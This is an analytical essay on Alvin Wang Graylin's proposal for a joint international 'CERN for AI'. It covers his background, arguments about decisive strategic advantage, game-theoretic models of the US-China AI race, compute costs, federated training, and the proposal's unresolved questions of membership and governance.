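# Alvin Wang Graylin's proposal for a joint international AGI research project

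## Who is Alvin Wang Graylin, and what is he proposing?

Alvin Wang Graylin is an American technology executive and policy scholar who wants the United States, China and other countries to stop building the most advanced artificial intelligence in rival laboratories and build it together. He calls the shared project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members would link existing data centres, train large models jointly and share the results with the world. Graylin has proposed this in talks, interviews and essays, usually in a paragraph or two.

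He spent his first nine years in China. In TED Radio Hour's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025), he said his American grandmother had gone there in 1937 to report on the war with Japan and fled in 1941, leaving his mother behind. The family moved to the United States and became citizens. In 1994 he helped Intel open its first office in China. A personal computer then cost $2,000 or $3,000, and he recalls the average Chinese income as $200 or $300 a year, but he still wrote a 20-page plan for creating a consumer market.

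Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile page, *Alvin W. Graylin*, lists senior roles at Intel, IBM, the security firm Trend Micro and HTC, the Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual reality headsets, as well as four start-ups of his own and investments in more than a hundred others. He worked in China for most of the past two decades and was there when the US government imposed its sanctions on Huawei and on chip-making equipment. According to Lawfare's *Alvin Wang Graylin*, he is now a fellow at Stanford and at the China centre of the Asia Society's policy institute, and a professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington.

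So he knows both industries from the inside, and he has money in the technology he wants to slow down. "I am a beneficiary of the AI boom, not a bystander," Graylin (2026) writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*. None of his listed jobs involved running a laboratory owned by several governments. John Ruwitch, NPR's technology correspondent, was glad to hear someone making the case, but told TED Radio Hour that Graylin seemed to be a product of Silicon Valley, where people are good at pitching audacious ideas. That seems fair, since the proposal reads more like a pitch than a charter.

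### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human cognitive work. In a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes it as intelligence as good as the average person's, enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who think the race to AGI will have a winner usually expect recursive self-improvement, in which an AGI works on its own design at machine speed and soon becomes an ASI. Its owner would then have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every rival permanently. Graylin rejects this account, and much of his case against racing depends on its being false.

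To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, which adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The chips and data-centre capacity are called compute. Graylin illustrates the scale with a Chinese food-delivery company that clustered 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, so stealing or sharing a model means copying its weights.

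An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Graylin, like much of the industry, calls such models "open source". A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A base model is a general model that others adapt into particular products. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, is an open-weight model that serves as a base. Graylin counts about 200,000 variants of it, which their makers produced by retraining it for a particular trade or shrinking it to fit on a laptop.

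### CERN, and what people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators on the border between France and Switzerland. Twelve European governments signed its convention in 1953, and the organisation was established in September 1954. It let countries that could not each afford a large accelerator own one together. Slovenia became its 25th member in June 2025.

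Each member state sends up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote, however much it pays. A simple majority settles most questions, but admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. Contributions are based on average net national income over recent years, so Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total.

Article II of the CERN convention matters most for the analogy. Under it, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Particle physicists can easily accept these rules because discoveries like the Higgs boson have little military or commercial use. A laboratory that trained frontier models under the same rules would be giving away technology that armies and companies want very much.

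Besides CERN, Graylin cites the International Space Station and ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, as precedents. Of the three, only ITER has both the United States and China as full partners. Neither country is a member state of CERN, and China has no part in the Space Station. Graylin also cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It differs from a joint laboratory because governments agreed to stop making something rather than to make something together.

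Graylin said on the radio that people had been discussing a "CERN for AI" for five or six years. The idea is a little older than that. The psychologist Gary Marcus cited CERN as a model for an international AI effort in a *New York Times* article in July 2017, and people have since used the name for plans with quite different purposes.

Some people envision a safety laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has considered a body that would coordinate international research on AI safety. It would need its own data centres and high-performance computers, as CERN has its accelerators, and staff to manage relations with governments and commercial laboratories. As described, the body would not need to build the world's most capable model.

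In Brussels, "CERN for AI" means a regional project. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council in which Europeans could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". ICFG, a European think tank, quotes her at the top of the executive summary of its report *CERN for AI*. The project would make Europe a third competitor in the race Graylin wants to end, since its aim, according to ICFG's *CERN for AI press release*, is to compete with the United States and China by developing large models within the bloc.

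Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the phrase for something much larger. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop AI that is safe, secure and in the global interest.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has expressed a similar view. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would favour a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said he thought so, and that he had always dreamed that researchers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as AGI came close. The exchange appears under "A CERN for AI" in New Savanna's blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His support is real, but it commits him to little because the question assumed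 an agreement that nobody knows how to get.

Graylin wants both an AI research body like CERN and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments keep their promises. The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* treats the two as competitors for political attention. It favors an inspectorate, arguing that limits on AI mean little unless an independent authority can verify them.

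### What Graylin has said, and when

Graylin's proposal for a joint laboratory, a "CERN for AI", came fairly late in his writing. *Our Next Reality*, his 2024 book with Louis Rosenberg, introduced a set of ideas, which he calls Abundanism, for running a society where machines have made most goods cheap. In January 2025, he and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, published "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race" in *MIT Technology Review*, calling for the two governments to cooperate. Looking back in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin cites the book as the source of Abundanism and a later essay, "Beyond Rivalry", as the source of the CERN for AI.

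That essay appeared in December 2025 in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of transformative AI. By his own summary it proposed a CERN for AI "focused on joint global safety and innovation research". Around it he set a good deal else:

- a Global Data Pool, so that models learn from the whole world's languages and cultures;
- an IAEA for AI, to regulate advanced systems once they exist;
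- a "Guardian AI" to protect people from bad actors and from themselves;
- a basic income combined with public services such as housing and health care;
- a "GI Bill for the AI Age", to retrain displaced workers;
- a Marshall Plan to help developing countries through the transition.

Graylin does not expect every part of the proposal to start immediately. The phrase "safety and innovation" leaves the laboratory's job fairly open, since it could describe either a safety institute or an organization that builds frontier models.

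Graylin reached a wider audience with "3 possible futures for AI", a TED conversation with the radio host Manoush Zomorodi. TED recorded it in November 2025, before the essay came out, and released it in January 2026. In it, Graylin says the world faces three possible futures, and he names each after a film or television series.

In the Elysium future, the big laboratories gain so much wealth and power that they take control of government, dividing society into trillionaires and everybody else. In the Mad Max future, an AI race between countries becomes an AI war, then a shooting war and possibly a nuclear one. The Star Trek future takes its name from a story in which the Vulcans, a rational alien species, bring advanced technology to Earth and people then live in plenty. Graylin said on TED Radio Hour that this time humans are making the rational helper themselves, so they can decide when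 it arrives and how to use it.

He told the same programme that Elysium is the most likely of the three scenarios, and that the descent into Mad Max might begin over Taiwan. This is thin as a forecast, because he gives no probabilities and part of his evidence for the war scenario is conversation with unnamed people in Washington who regard such a war as inevitable. The three scenarios also omit a middle one, in which the rivals keep building separately but agree on a few safety rules. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed roughly that in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump said the two governments were considering "some kind of mechanism on guardrails". The scenarios are useful mostly because they give the joint laboratory a purpose, as one of the ways Graylin hopes to reach the Star Trek future.

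The talk proposes a joint project as well as better relations. *3 possible futures for AI* (2026), an Academic English UK teaching sheet for language students, paraphrases the idea as one international laboratory that would pool the world's technical talent and resources, instead of hundreds competing in isolation.

Graylin gave a fuller account in an interview broadcast by TED Radio Hour on 19 December 2025. He said countries could link their existing data centres into "federated networks", in which separate sites work together, and "train large models together" on them instead of building trillions of dollars' worth of new data centres. Groups of countries, or the whole world, would share the capital cost and the results, which makes this a much broader project than a safety institute. He named Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as advocates of the same type of model and complained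 that politicians were not listening.

In May 2026 Graylin returned to the subject of the AI race with *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society. It criticized the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* followed on 1 June and again called for a CERN for AI, among other measures.

Graylin distinguished the joint project from his other proposals most clearly in a mid-2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. Asked what Washington should do, he began with safety, which he called a "no-brainer". He wanted hotlines between rival governments so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for one by the other. He also wanted them to warn each other about security holes in their banks and power grids, and to control the machines that synthesise viruses and proteins. Governments could do all of this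 while still building their own models. "Outside of safety", he proposed a joint project modelled on CERN. He said about a hundred laboratories are duplicating one another's work to build models that differ by a few per cent. If they worked together, he argued, existing data centres would be enough to build one very capable model, which each company could then adapt for its own market, such as medicine or business.

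Of the meanings in circulation, Brundage's single development effort best fits Graylin's spoken descriptions. The safety laboratory fits only part of the wording he uses for the Stanford essay, and the European project does not fit at all. It is less clear whether he is proposing to build AGI. He does not name AGI as the laboratory's goal in either the radio interview or the Council on Foreign Relations interview, and in the second he describes a shared base model. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, he does tell policymakers to treat safe AGI as a public good and find ways to share it. A joint laboratory that went on to build AGI would suit that advice, but Graylin has not said whether the laboratory should try to build it.

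## Why does he think a shared project would be better than a race?

Graylin thinks that winning the race would bring no lasting advantage, that the United States and China would each gain more by cooperating, and that the world is paying about a hundred laboratories to build nearly the same model. The case for cooperating depends a good deal on the first claim.

### Does the first country to AGI win for good?

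In his May 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Graylin rejects three assumptions behind the idea of a decisive strategic advantage: that AGI is a finish line, that the United States can keep its lead by denying China chips, and that the winner takes everything. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and AI systems will keep improving after they pass any threshold, so he sees no point at which the race ends. He notes that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

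The lack of a finish line proves less than he suggests, because a country can dominate its rivals by being far enough ahead for long enough. The length of the lead therefore matters most. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and says it shrank while Washington was tightening its chip controls. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, from April 2026, gives the same figure, but it shares much of its wording with his essay, so it adds no independent support. Neither article explains how the gap was measured.

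In his June essay, Graylin cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap at 2.7%. That figure does not convert into months, because a laboratory might need a week or a year to make up the last few points on a test. In July the Chinese laboratory Moonshot topped an American coding leaderboard with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By December the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. So his estimate looks about right, though perhaps a little low.

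Hawks read the same situation differently. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says China is behind in several critical areas, especially general-purpose models and the hardware to run them, and argues that Beijing gains by slowing everyone else down. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. American companies also have far more computing power, but so far this has given them only a short lead.

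Graylin also draws evidence from the market. Usage data from Cursor, a coding tool, showed a different favourite model almost every month of 2025. In April 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek priced its V4 Pro model at $0.87 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At the end of May he counted six Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, which fits his argument that customers switch easily and won't pay much more for a slightly better model.

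This is good evidence that a short lead will not make a company rich, but weaker evidence that it will not make a government more powerful, because a government that believed its model could disable an enemy's defences would not sell access to it.

If AI systems take over AI research and make it ten times faster, a rival three months behind would lack progress that used to take 30 months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, the second country to reach AGI has no control over what happens, so each country prefers even a small chance of controlling AGI safely to waiting, and both race although they know that they may destroy everyone.

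Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that even if it would, a country that fears a rival would gain one has just as much reason to seek an agreement or deter the rival as to race.

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Graylin himself answers that even a very intelligent mind wouldn't know everything. A mind with an IQ of a million, shut in a room with only game shows to watch, would know little about the world. Discoveries require experiments, which take time. That seems right for biology or weapons design, but it is less convincing for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that changing one line of code can bring a five- or tenfold gain.

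He also doubts that anyone would use such a model to attack, since a strike on China's power grid would bring retaliation. But a decisive advantage would prevent retaliation, so he is assuming that the advantage wouldn't be decisive, which is what he needs to show. He argues more convincingly that a three-month lead would matter little because armies are slow to adopt new models. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

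Graylin adds that the loudest believers in decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the China race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Interested parties can still be right. Graylin has good evidence that leads are short now, but much less evidence that they would stay short once AI did most of the research.

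### The stag hunt

Graylin thinks Washington treats the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. He thinks a stag hunt fits better. In that game, two hunters can work together to catch a stag, which feeds both for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. If one goes after the stag while the other hunts hares, the stag hunter gets nothing.

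Counting a month as four weeks, the payoffs in weeks of food are:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 4 for each | 0 for the first, 1 for the second |
| **First hunter: hare** | 1 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 for each |

If both are hunting the stag, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both are hunting hares, so the game has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria. The better choice depends on how much each hunter trusts the other to join the stag hunt. If the other joins with probability *q*, hunting the stag yields 4*q* weeks of food on average, while hunting hares always yields one, so the stag is better when *q* is above 1/4.

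That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on the trusting hunter losing only a week's food. If a country that holds back while its rival races ahead loses the equivalent of ten weeks' food, cooperating yields 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*). That is better than hunting the hare only if *q* is above 11/14, or about 79%.

A large prize for defecting makes cooperation even harder. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, separates two motives for refusing to cooperate. Greed is what a player gains by defecting when the partner cooperates, and fear is what a player avoids losing by defecting when the partner defects too. In Graylin's hunt, greed is 1 − 4 = −3 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1, so only fear gives the hunters a reason to defect. If a hunter who abandoned a cooperating partner could catch something worth six weeks, greed would rise to 2. Defecting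 would then be better whatever the partner did, because it would bring six weeks instead of four, or one instead of none. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the prize exceeds four weeks.

Graylin's version of the stag hunt leaves out a decisive strategic advantage, a prize that one country could win alone and keep for itself, because he assumes that nobody is likely to catch the stag alone. He casts the United States as the lone stag hunter, chasing ASI, while China collects hares by spreading practical AI through its economy. But people in Washington who believe in decisive advantage think a lone hunter can catch this stag and keep all of it. The analogy cannot persuade them unless Graylin first convinces them that one country is unlikely to win that prize alone.

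His picture of China is fairly accurate. The government's "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in six key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. When Washington offered to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Graylin says are about twice as good as Huawei's, Beijing held back from buying them to protect its own chipmakers. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* likewise describes AGI as less central for China's leading developers. But some major companies are exceptions, and Brookings names DeepSeek and Alibaba among those that talk of trying to achieve AGI.

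Cooperation may make sense even if the first superintelligence could defeat any later one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes that assumption and gives each side a choice to build or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. A side that builds alone wins *W* if its system works as intended, but with probability *p* it does not, and everyone suffers a catastrophe of size *D*. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* is larger than *pD*. Once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), each side does better to pause if the other pauses, which makes the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

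The size of *W* is debatable. One commenter pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The model also treats cooperation as pausing, whereas Graylin eventually wants the players to build AGI together.

Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), give a more general condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, through accidents, misuse or war.

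A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is larger, it is stable for both to go slowly but also for both to race, so each country still needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and an extra 20% chance of a prize 60 points better is worth 12. Cooperation is stable if both countries rate the shared risk above 12. When Graylin denies that the winner gets a lasting advantage, he is in effect saying that *A* and *B* are close. If *B* were 90, accelerating would gain only 2, and a fairly small shared risk would outweigh it.

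A joint project could have a similar effect because its members would share the prize. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first, even in the pessimistic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. This is probably the best game-theoretic argument for Graylin's proposal, and it holds even if he is wrong about decisive advantage.

He concedes that a single stag hunt is too simple. He describes commerce between the two countries as a repeated stag hunt and national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps because each side can punish the other for cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows that in a single round, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Graylin recommends tit-for-tat, which means cooperating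 first and then copying the other side's last move. His claim that this is "mathematically optimal" is too strong, since the best strategy depends on the opponent and on how long the game lasts, and AGI might end the game.

### When is "later"?

Graylin wants both countries to start by spreading useful AI and dealing with immediate risks, and to pursue ASI jointly later, when they know more about managing its dangers. In the meantime, he wants the United States to spend less on data centres and regulate its AI laboratories. This order makes sense if ASI is far away, but if it is close, one country may build it before the joint project begins.

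Abraham and colleagues have a repeated version of their game that makes the problem precise. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect ordinary returns from AI while they wait. When both have been going slowly, neither gains by accelerating as long as

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *C* is a country's return for the round when both go slowly and *F* is its return from accelerating alone. Keep the gain of 12 from the earlier example and set *c* at 2, so that the square bracket comes to 10. If AGI has a 90% chance of not arriving this round, going slowly together must pay about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is only 50%, it must pay 10 more.

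So cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, at least while governments are more tempted by the prize than afraid of the danger. If they fear the danger more, perhaps after a serious accident or because both governments have become more worried about criminals and terrorists using the technology, the bracket is negative and a nearer AGI makes restraint more attractive. Waiting could then help Graylin's plan. Otherwise, he would be asking for joint work on ASI when each side had the most reason to work alone.

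Other people would put the agreement first. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post by a contributor to the plan, describes a joint system of AI regulation as the plan's linchpin. *FP! Week In Review #41* summarises the plan as a US-China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and compares its premise to an absurdity that discredits everything built on it. Such a deal may well be unrealistic, but it would at least set a date for "later". Graylin gives no date and does not explain what would keep either country from building superintelligence in the meantime.

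The order is even less clear in his Council on Foreign Relations interview, where he suggests pooling existing data centres for a shared base model without any waiting period. Perhaps he considers a base model one of the smaller goals.

### A hundred laboratories building the same model

Graylin's economic argument for a shared project does not depend on any theory of superintelligence. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that because the laboratories duplicate each other's work, demand for chips, memory, energy and water is "a hundredfold what the real demand could be". He said a gigawatt of data-centre capacity used to cost $10 billion to $12 billion and, after two or three years of this duplication, costs $45 billion to $50 billion. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 10 to 40 each year. He concludes that the laboratories are bidding up each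 other's costs while the price of what they sell collapses.

Competition for scarce chips surely explains part of the increase. Better chips may explain another part, since a gigawatt of new chips does more computing than a gigawatt of old ones and can cost more without being worse value.

The hundredfold figure is much too high. Data centres also run finished models for customers, and merging the laboratories would not remove that work. Suppose that *n* equal laboratories spend a share *t* of all compute on training that duplicates one another's. A single project would need only 1/*n* of that share, so total demand would fall to

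(1 − *t*) + *t*/*n*

of its old level. With *t* at 0.4 and ten laboratories, this is 0.6 + 0.04, or 64%. With a hundred laboratories it is 60.4%, hardly any lower. However many laboratories merge, the saving can never exceed *t*. To get Graylin's figure, there would have to be a hundred equal laboratories and nobody using AI for anything.

The value of 0.4 is only an illustration, because companies seldom publish how they divide their compute between training, experiments and serving customers. The laboratories are also unequal. The $650 billion that Brookings reports comes from four companies, and Graylin counts only 10 or 12 near-frontier models in China. If the joint project had to match the largest laboratory, and that laboratory did a quarter of all the duplicated training, demand would fall by 30%. On $650 billion, that would still save nearly $200 billion a year.

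The drawback of a shared project is that it could miss approaches that independent laboratories would find, as Graylin's favourite success story suggests. DeepSeek was a laboratory of about a hundred people that grew out of a hedge fund. It could not buy the best American chips, so it found ways to build good models with less computing power. By Graylin's account, the Chinese government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek until its models came out. A committee running the world's only large laboratory would probably not have picked DeepSeek's approach in advance.

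The joint project could keep several teams working on different approaches. In the example with ten laboratories, keeping three separate teams would leave demand at 72% instead of 64%, so the project could preserve some variety without adding much demand. But the teams would still answer to the same funders, and an outsider with an odd idea would have fewer places to take it.

Variety matters more if Graylin is right about where progress comes from. He says that ten times as much compute may only halve a model's error rate, while a better algorithm can do much more. By that reckoning, ten equal laboratories that put all their training capacity into one model would halve its error rate. They might gain more by sharing their ideas, and open-weight developers already share many of theirs without a joint laboratory. Graylin says that two or three million researchers can work on an open model,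 compared with 2,000 to 5,000 inside a proprietary laboratory. In his June essay, he adds that new algorithms might make the present reliance on scale obsolete. That is a good reason to build fewer data centres, but a weaker reason to link the existing ones.

Reducing the number of competitors might matter more for safety than for cost. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when there are more than a critical number of firms, they race towards AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Mergers can improve outcomes in some versions of their model. But giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and a project that pooled the world's data centres would have more resources than any laboratory has had.

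A shared project would also weaken the competition that keeps any one laboratory's lead short. Graylin says no laboratory dominates because many others are building nearly the same model, a few weeks or months behind. If they all merged, no rival would be close enough to check the joint project, and its members would have to control it themselves.

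## How would the project be run, and who would benefit?

Graylin has said a fair amount about what the joint project would build, less about who would join it, and almost nothing about who would run it. In his interviews and 2026 essays, he names no headquarters, budget, voting rule or owner. Few proposals specify these at this stage, but some of the missing rules affect whether the project could achieve his goals for it.

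### Structure

Under the plan Graylin outlined to the Council on Foreign Relations, the laboratories would pool their efforts, train one model in existing data centres, and then each adapt it.

Graylin says only that everybody should pull together, which could mean anything from lending researchers to merging laboratories. The savings he describes would require the laboratories to stop training their own models, because otherwise the shared model would only add to the existing hundred. He doesn't say whether they would stop by choice, by contract or by law. Rivals that agree to stop competing on their main product can also expect scrutiny from competition authorities.

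Training one model across many sites is possible but awkward. Usually, each group of chips works on different text, calculates how the model's weights should change, and averages its result with the other groups' results before starting the next round. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of the one the Chinese food-delivery company trained, each exchange moves 3.2 trillion bytes at two bytes per weight. That takes 64 seconds on a line carrying 400 gigabits a second. If a round of calculation takes 30 seconds, the chips spend about two-thirds of their time waiting. To reduce the wait, each site can work alone for many rounds before averaging. With one exchange every 500 rounds, the chips wait less than half a per cent of the time, though the model may learn a little less well. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that Graylin's "federated networks" are a reasonable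 idea.

Getting the data centres would be harder. Most of the big ones belong to companies that also use them to serve customers. Graylin doesn't say whether the project would rent them, receive them as contributions or take them over.

There are already examples in the industry of the last step, in which companies adapt the model. In his Asia Society essay, Graylin recalls that the company behind Cursor presented Composer 2 as a model it had trained itself, but it turned out to be a retrained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company can evidently build a serious product on another developer's base model.

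Graylin says the laboratories would "still have a good business model", which is probably true of some. According to the same essay, the Chinese company Z.AI earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines, which it could also do with a shared model. MiniMax, another Chinese company, earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and it would have to sell access to a model that every competitor also had. The project most needs help from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are closer to MiniMax's position and so would have the most to lose.

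It is also unclear whether the project would ever finish. Graylin talks about what happens "once that model is there", which suggests that one training run would be enough. But he also says a new model takes the lead every week or two. A shared model would soon be out of date unless the project kept training successors, which would require permanent staff and funding.

### What "Beyond Rivalry" adds

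In his Stanford essay, Graylin makes the laboratory part of a wider policy for the United States and China. Greenwood (2025) outlines the essay in *The Digitalist Papers – Volume 2 Summary*. An OpenAI agent assembled the summary under Greenwood's instructions, so it is a guide to the essay's contents, not its exact wording.

By this account, the two countries would keep competing in some areas, such as commercial products and defence, while cooperating on safety, standards, energy and open science, including through a research centre like CERN. Keeping these areas separate would let the governments start cooperating without having to trust each other about everything.

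A base model that a company adapts for hospitals can also help an army plan operations or find security flaws in an enemy's software. CERN's convention bars it from military work, but Graylin has not said whether his laboratory would have a similar rule. Such a rule would be hard to enforce once armies had the model's weights.

China could contribute energy to the project. Graylin says it builds more new generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and the United States has more of the chips. But nobody can send electricity across the Pacific, so the project could use China's energy only by doing some of its training there, with either American or Chinese chips.

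Graylin has explained the Global Data Pool better than the rest of the proposal. He told TED Radio Hour that it should hold everyone's science, history, languages and cultures. According to Academic English UK, he argued in his TED talk against "sovereign AI", meaning models that countries build for themselves, on the grounds that a model trained on one nation's data will be more biased than one trained on the whole world's.

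More varied data would surely help a model with languages it now handles badly, but it would not settle what the model should say about Taiwan. Developers influence such answers after the main training, by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. Graylin's three steps offer a partial solution, because the project could release the raw model and leave each country to do this later training itself. He told the radio programme that Chinese laboratories already do something similar, censoring the versions they offer at home but not the ones foreigners download. But the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 also avoided subjects that Beijing censors, and the American company Perplexity retrained it in early 2025 for that reason. Graylin's plan depends on countries being able to change a released model in this way.

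The pool would need limits too. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the US government was wrong to open its national laboratories' data to AI companies, because nuclear, chemical and biological data would be very damaging in the wrong hands. He would rather keep such data in places with a record of guarding secrets. Someone would have to decide which parts of "everybody's science" to leave out of the pool.

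### Membership

Graylin wants "groups of countries or the world" to invest together, which could mean very different projects. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory for the United States and China alone, which would have to satisfy two governments, while a worldwide project might have to satisfy nearly two hundred. Graylin doesn't say how many countries would have to sign before work began, who could admit or expel a member, or whether companies would be members themselves or work for the member governments.

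China's place is clearer. "Beyond Rivalry" is a framework for the United States and China, and the Asia Society essay calls for the United States to eventually pursue superintelligence with China. A version without China might still save money, but it would leave in place the rivalry Graylin most wants to end.

The appeal for smaller countries would be a model that nobody could take away from them. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline, and that OpenAI then had to get approval for every customer of its 5.6 model. A foreign hospital that relied on either model could have lost it because of a decision in Washington. This risk is a better reason for sovereign AI than the argument about data, which Graylin rejects. A shared project could address it by guaranteeing access to every member, but he hasn't proposed such a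 guarantee.

His promise to share the results with the world also gives countries a reason not to pay. Suppose the project costs $100 billion and 20 countries pay $5 billion each. If everyone gets the model anyway, a country that stays out saves $5 billion and loses nothing, provided the others go ahead. If enough countries reason this way, the project won't happen. Members would need something that outsiders didn't get, such as earlier access, a say in what the laboratory builds, or work for their own companies and scientists, but the larger these privileges were, the less fully the results would be shared with the world.

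### Governance

Voting would be hard to arrange because the likely members are so unequal. If each country had one vote, as at CERN, the United States could supply most of the chips and be outvoted by countries that supplied almost none. If votes were proportional to AI spending, China would have only 5% to 7% of the two countries' combined vote. Graylin says the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI and China spends $50 billion to $80 billion. Giving both countries a veto would protect them, but either could then block any decision.

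Graylin has not said who could halt a training run, or on what evidence. This seems the most serious gap in his proposal, since a joint project might produce a more capable model than any laboratory could build alone. If every member must agree before a run continues, a government could veto it because it is worried about the model, or because it is falling behind and wants time to catch up at home. If stopping a run takes a majority, a government that thinks the model is becoming dangerous may be unable to stop it.

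Linking existing data centres would give each site's host some power, because it could switch off its own chips whatever the rules said. But in the training method described above, every site normally keeps a complete copy of the weights, so the host and the other sites could carry on without each other. Nobody could shut down the whole project unless the members designed a way to do so.

Graylin proposes an "IAEA for AI", but he hasn't said whether it would supervise the joint laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report its inspectors' findings to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a reactor. According to Greenwood, the essay also proposes reciprocal transparency and gradual trust-building through tit-for-tat. These measures would help two governments reach the point of founding a laboratory, but wouldn't provide a way to run it.

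### Who gets the model, and who gets the money?

Graylin's joint project would give people access to the model and the discoveries made with it. He relies mostly on other policies to give people income from the wealth the model would produce.

Graylin promised on TED Radio Hour to share the results with the world, which sounds like open weights and published research. He described slightly narrower access to the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that "the various labs" would receive the model and build on it. These statements could both be true if everyone could download the model but the laboratories had the skill to do more with it. He doesn't say who would own the weights, whether companies would pay a fee, or what would happen to discoveries. If a company adapted the model for medicine and found a drug with it, the company might patent the drug and charge patients in poor countries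 for it, even though the model was free.

Cheap access to a model doesn't guarantee cheap products either. In an essay from the same Stanford volume as Graylin's, summarised by Greenwood, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model a country that imports AI from firms with monopoly power. They find that wages fall, consumer prices stay high and national income flows abroad. A shared base model would remove one source of that power, but a few companies might still control the chips, the private data or the apps people use to access AI.

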